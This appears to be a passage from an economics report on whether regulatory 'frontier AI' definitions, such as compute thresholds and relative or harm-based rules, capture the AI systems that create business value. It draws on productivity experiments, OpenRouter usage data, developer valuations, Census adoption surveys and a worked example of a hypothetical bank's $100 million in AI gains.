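Like economists' typologies, this evidence almost never shows how close the model in use was to the frontier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue includes sales of their small, cheap models as well as their best ones. McKinsey asks companies about AI in general, and firm-level studies usually record only whether a firm uses AI.

Demirer and colleagues are the main exception. They matched models to scores on a capability index for 87% of OpenRouter's tokens, so they can measure how far below the best model most use was. But their data only cover purchases. If a firm sent a million tokens to a mid-range model, the data don't show whether the result saved the firm money or whether a better model would have saved more.

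Researchers can't simply combine the two kinds of evidence, because firms that pay for the best models differ from other firms. They may have better programmers, harder problems or more money. If they are also more productive, the model may account for little of the difference.

Timing adds to the difficulty. Productivity studies often take a year or more to appear, while the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its place for only a few months. By the time economists know how a model affected the firms that used it, many of those firms have switched to another.

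A direct test of how much value a frontier model adds would be fairly simple to design. A company could randomly give some staff the leading model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same tools and training, and compare the finished work, the time spent correcting it and the total cost. Repeating the test with programmers, translators and accountants would show where a more capable model is worth its price. Without such experiments, the field data can show that some kinds of AI are useful, but not how much of their value depends on using a frontier model.

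## Whether threshold definitions capture the systems that create value

Because field data rarely record which model people used, they can't show directly whether the systems above a frontier threshold are the ones that create value. The case for thinking so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. AI creates more value as it becomes more capable.
2. The capabilities that threshold definitions track are the ones that pay.
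3. The value comes more from models than from the applications people build on them.
4. Systems below the threshold add little.

An analyst who treats each new leading model as a measure of AI's economic progress relies on all four, though few people would defend them all outright. The first is partly true, the second is true mainly of software, the third is doubtful, and the fourth is false.

### Value and capability

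*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tests the first premise with an experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as evaluating vendor contracts. They were randomly assigned to work with one of thirteen language models or with none. They earned $15 a task, or $30 if experienced peers graded the work at least 5 out of 7. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%.

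The same experiment gives some reason for doubt. Having any model, compared with having none, raised base earnings per minute by 81%. A model one year newer cut the time per task by 8%, which let people do only about 9% more tasks in the same time, so having a model mattered much more than having the latest. The 8% may be too high, because Merali puts the workers without AI at month zero of progress, which could mix the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having one at all. The quality of people's finished work also didn't improve from one generation of models to the next, although the models' unaided work did. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough.

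But the tasks took only about 26 minutes on average, and an older model may have been adequate for many of them. Buyers with harder problems do pay for quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most used models despite its high price, and GPT-5 Pro had customers at about eighteen times the price of Sonnet 4. These figures compare different models, and the cheaper ones were often weaker, so they don't show how customers would respond if one model's price changed.

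These results are consistent if each use of AI requires some minimum ability. Suppose translation requires 120 on an invented scale, customer service 130 and unsupervised programming 155. Improving a model from 135 to 145 helps with none of these, while improving it from 150 to 160 makes unsupervised programming possible. Value across the economy then rises with capability, but in steps, and many users gain nothing from the newest model.

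### The capabilities that pay

Threshold definitions track general ability, dangerous ability or training compute. A bank's fraud detector needs little of any of these. It learns from the bank's own transactions, and Benthall and Clark point out that developers of general models lack such private data during pre-training. The system in the Swedish mammography trial would fail almost every test of general ability, yet it helped radiologists find more cancers. Dangerous ability is an even poorer guide to economic value, since lawful customers don't pay for help making a dangerous pathogen.

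Programming best supports the second premise. A model that can find and fix flaws in a large program can probably also find flaws to exploit, so the same skill attracts customers and worries regulators. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and programming is the largest use of language models on OpenRouter. A definition based on this skill will therefore include many of the models that programmers pay most for.

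A compute threshold only partly captures the systems that create value. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement in time saved to more training compute and 44% to better algorithms, so a count of operations would leave out nearly half of that improvement.

The gains also varied by task. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. The second figure is probably out of date, because participants could use the models only through a chat window with few tools, and agents have improved a lot since.

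### Who gets paid for the value

Investors seem to believe models will capture a lot of value. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites funding rounds that valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion.

Those prices depend mostly on sales far in the future. Peterson calculates how much revenue would justify them, using a discount rate of 15% and assuming that 25% of revenue eventually remains as cash. OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $1.32 trillion in ten years, which would leave about $330 billion in cash. If the cash then grew by 2% a year, everything after year ten would be worth this much today:

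$330 billion × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) ÷ 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $640 billion

That is three-quarters of the valuation. OpenAI and Anthropic together would need $2.79 trillion a year, or $733 billion with a 10% discount rate and a 40% cash margin. The valuations are therefore better evidence of investors' hopes than of what models contribute now.

A developer also isn't necessarily paid for the value its system creates. In one of Peterson's cases, GPT-5 proposed experiments in protein production, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in an automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40% cut in production costs for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product derived from the work, and the companies haven't disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

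If a gain requires both the model and the laboratory, removing either would lose all of it, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between them. A more useful measure is how much of the gain would remain if the firm replaced each part with the next best one. The model will be harder to replace than the firm's laboratory, data or customers when no other model can do the task, but usually easier when several models are about equally good.

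Model developers are also moving into applications. OpenAI took majority ownership of a company that deploys AI for customers, and Anthropic committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for similar work. They probably wouldn't spend this much on deployment if a strong model delivered most of its value without it.

### Systems below the threshold

The fourth premise conflicts with most of the field evidence. Analytical systems are the most common kind in inventories of real uses, and Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens go to models well below the frontier.

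Low prices can themselves create value. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of language models has halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship prices show no clear decline, because models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

Suppose a bank handles 500 million customer messages a year and, before paying for the model, saves 4.2 cents on each one that AI answers. With an open-weight model that costs 0.2 cents a message, it would gain $20 million. With a reasoning model at 31.5 times the price, or 6.3 cents, it would lose $10.5 million, even if the answers were equally good.

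A defender of the fourth premise can reply that the cheap model's abilities derive from the leading models. Distillation transfers a leading model's abilities to other models, its release shows rivals what is achievable, and open-weight models have often caught up within months. A single leading model also underlies many products, from coding agents to office assistants, so a short list of frontier models can affect a large part of the economy.

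This is a good reason for economists to watch the frontier, which shows what cheap models will soon be able to do. But it doesn't justify crediting the leaders with all the later value. If they made a use worth $20 million a year possible two years sooner, they added $40 million once, not $20 million a year indefinitely. The reply also doesn't apply to most systems that detect fraud or read mammograms, whose developers didn't need to start from a leading language model.

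### Definitions made to find danger

A simpler defence of threshold definitions is that they are meant to identify dangerous systems, not valuable ones, so leaving out software that reads X-rays is not a mistake.

The defence works for the laws, but it is also a reason not to use their categories in economics. The people who chose 10²⁵ operations as a threshold offer no support for treating the models above it as "the AI that matters" in economic analysis.

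### Six systems under five definitions

The table applies one version of each kind of definition to the six test systems. The relative definition is the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule. The harm-based definition covers general models that could cause severe harm. The compute definition is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company definition, a broad reading of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, covers any system from a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI. The functional definition is Castellacci's, reduced to technology and objective.

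| Test system | Relative | Harm-based | Compute | Company | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leader | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly | Yes | Generative, any objective |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the model | Depends on the developer | Generative, any objective |
| Small distilled model | If it keeps enough general ability | If it keeps dangerous abilities | No | Depends on the developer | Generative, any objective |
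| Coding agent | Underlying model only | Underlying model only | Underlying model only | Probably not | Generative, efficiency |
| Protein-design model | No | No, though it may be dangerous | No | Depends on the developer | Generative, search |
| Mammography reader | No | No | No | Depends on the developer | Perceptual, efficiency |

The definitions classify the small distilled model differently because the relative and harm-based definitions are based on what it can do, whereas the compute definition is based on how much compute its developer used to train it. The open-weight model can fall on either side of the compute threshold for a similar reason. Llama 3.1 405B was above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 was below it.

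In the coding agent example, the first three definitions cover only the purchased model, and the company definition probably doesn't cover the company that built the agent. Only the functional definition applies to the agent itself, which is the product customers pay for.

Identical software can also get different results in the company column, depending on who developed it. Mammogram-reading software from Google would come from a covered company, while the same software from a start-up wouldn't. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to supervise how a company behaves, but it doesn't affect how many cancers the software detects.

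The functional definition excludes nothing, which suits a census of AI use but gives a regulator no way to decide which systems need attention. It also leaves the first three rows incomplete, because a model has no objective until somebody uses it for something.

### A bank's $100 million

An invented bank gains $100 million a year from AI:

| Use of AI | Yearly gain | On a frontier model? | On a general-purpose model? |
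|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and credit models | $55 million | No | No |
| Document imaging | $10 million | No | No |
| Customer service with a cheap open model | $20 million | No | Yes |
| Coding agents on a leading model | $15 million | Yes | Yes |
| **Share of the total** | **100%** | **15%** | **35%** |

All three shares are correct. The same accounts support both a report that AI earns the bank $100 million and one that frontier AI earns it $15 million.

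The frontier share assumes that the customer service model is below the threshold, which may not hold under every definition. If the bank ran Llama 3.1 405B, the frontier share would be 35% under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the bank switched to DeepSeek-V3 and gained the same amount, the share would fall to 15%.

The bank would also lose less than that 15% by giving up the leading model. If the same coding agents would gain it $11 million a year with last year's model, staying at the frontier is worth $4 million a year, minus any difference in price between the two models.

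The largest item may also be the hardest to see from outside, because an analyst who studied only AI vendors' revenue would miss any fraud and credit models the bank built itself.

### Present value and growth

Now suppose the gain from coding agents doubles to $30 million and nothing else changes. The total rises to $115 million:

| | First year | Second year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
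| Frontier | 15% | 26% | 100% |
| General-purpose | 35% | 43% | 100% |
| All AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Frontier models now account for about a quarter of the bank's gain from AI and for all of the growth in that gain since last year. Most of the value therefore comes from older kinds of AI, even though all the new value comes from frontier models. Some disputes about whether frontier AI matters to the economy probably arise because one side is describing the total value in a given year and the other is describing the change from the year before.

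If the coding gain kept doubling every year, it would reach 41% of the total after two years and 59% after three. But if the bank spends $200 million a year on programming, agents can't save it more than that, so the gain couldn't double a fourth time, to $240 million, unless the agents also let the bank build useful things it couldn't have built before. A share of growth is therefore good evidence about the near future but only weak evidence about where growth will stop.

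### Adoption estimates that move with the question

Surveys of AI use rarely distinguish between the bank's four applications. The US Census Bureau's figures of 7% and 17% of firms, often compared to show how much wording matters, come from different dates. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), 7% of firms said in early 2025 that they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said so by late 2025. The figure jumped to 17% when the Bureau began asking in November about "any of its business functions".

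Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The whole increase since early 2025 then breaks down into growth under the old question, the change of wording, and growth under the new one:

24.6 ÷ 7 = (10 ÷ 7) × (17.3 ÷ 10) × (24.6 ÷ 17.3)

3.5 ≈ 1.4 × 1.7 × 1.4

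Adoption roughly doubled after adjusting for the change in wording, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the 3.5-fold increase that appears when all the figures are treated as one series.

None of these questions is about frontier models. The Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning, so the bank could have answered "yes" because of its fraud models alone. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) notes that the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026 because an executive order renamed AI. The question includes a note that SI used to be called AI, and its examples include forecasting and quality control. Even so, some firms may take the name literally and leave out their older systems.

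Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A firm can therefore count as an adopter in surveys without a measurable gain from AI.

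### Wrong comparisons between firms

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 21% of the large American companies in that index had AI deeply integrated into their processes or in production in 2025. It also cites a Census figure of 19.8% for all American firms. These two figures can't show whether large firms use AI more than small ones, because the first requires serious use and the second counts any use in the past two weeks. In the Census data, where every firm answers the same question, about 40% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

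Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms seemed to show the opposite. The St. Louis Fed traces the discrepancy largely to the European firm survey, which lists eight AI technologies and asks about their use for any business purpose. When the comparison was limited to use in production, 7% of American firms used AI in early 2025, compared with about 4% of firms in the EU.

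A frontier measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second bank of the same size gains $40 million a year from AI, all of it through a leading model. The first bank gains $15 million from frontier AI and $100 million from AI as a whole. An investor who ranked the two by their use of leading models would put the second bank first, even though it gains less from AI overall.

Even a correct total doesn't show which firm is in the stronger position. Mandl and colleagues observe that a company can use AI extensively and still face heavy pressure from it, for example because customers can now do the work themselves. Another company with little visible AI use may be safe because it has data nobody else can get.

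### Mistaken forecasts

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison updated the chart a year later. Under the Census question's new, broader wording, the share for companies of the same size was about 30% in February 2026 and 40% in October. The new wording explains most of the jump from 12% to 30% but not the later rise to 40%, so adoption among large companies hadn't peaked. Several early papers had similarly read the low Census figures as a sign that firms were slow to adopt AI.

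Forecasts based on frontier models can instead overstate the gains from AI. If leading models became twice as valuable to the first bank, its total gain from AI would rise by only 15%. Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade if models stay cheap to run. That estimate extrapolates from half-hour tasks with a chatbot, so it depends heavily on the same gains appearing in longer and messier work.

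Usage can also grow much faster than revenue. Peterson reports that OpenAI's token volume on the developer platform Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Extrapolating from token volume would have greatly overstated sales.

Forecasts of developers' revenue also depend on how broadly they define the market. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it to justify their 2026 valuations under Peterson's stricter assumptions, and 15% under the looser ones. An analyst who estimated that market from all uses of AI, including the fraud models that banks build for themselves, would make both targets look easier to reach than they are.

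### Choosing a definition for a question about value

For most questions about business value, an analyst needs a functional definition first and a relative one second. The first bank shows how the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable definition | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the bank gain from AI? | Functional, covering every application | $100 million |
| How much of that gain runs on general-purpose models? | General-purpose AI | $35 million |
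| How much runs on a leading model? | Relative, with a stated date and permitted lag | $15 million |
| What would it lose by using last year's model? | Relative, with a comparison of the two models | $4 million, before the price difference |
| Where did last year's growth come from? | Functional, measured in both years | Coding agents |

The table omits compute, harm and company definitions because none of these questions is about them. They matter when an analyst wants to know which suppliers face new legal duties and might pass on the cost.

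An analyst who knows the gain from each application and the model behind it can calculate the frontier share under any of these definitions, and recalculate it when the frontier moves.
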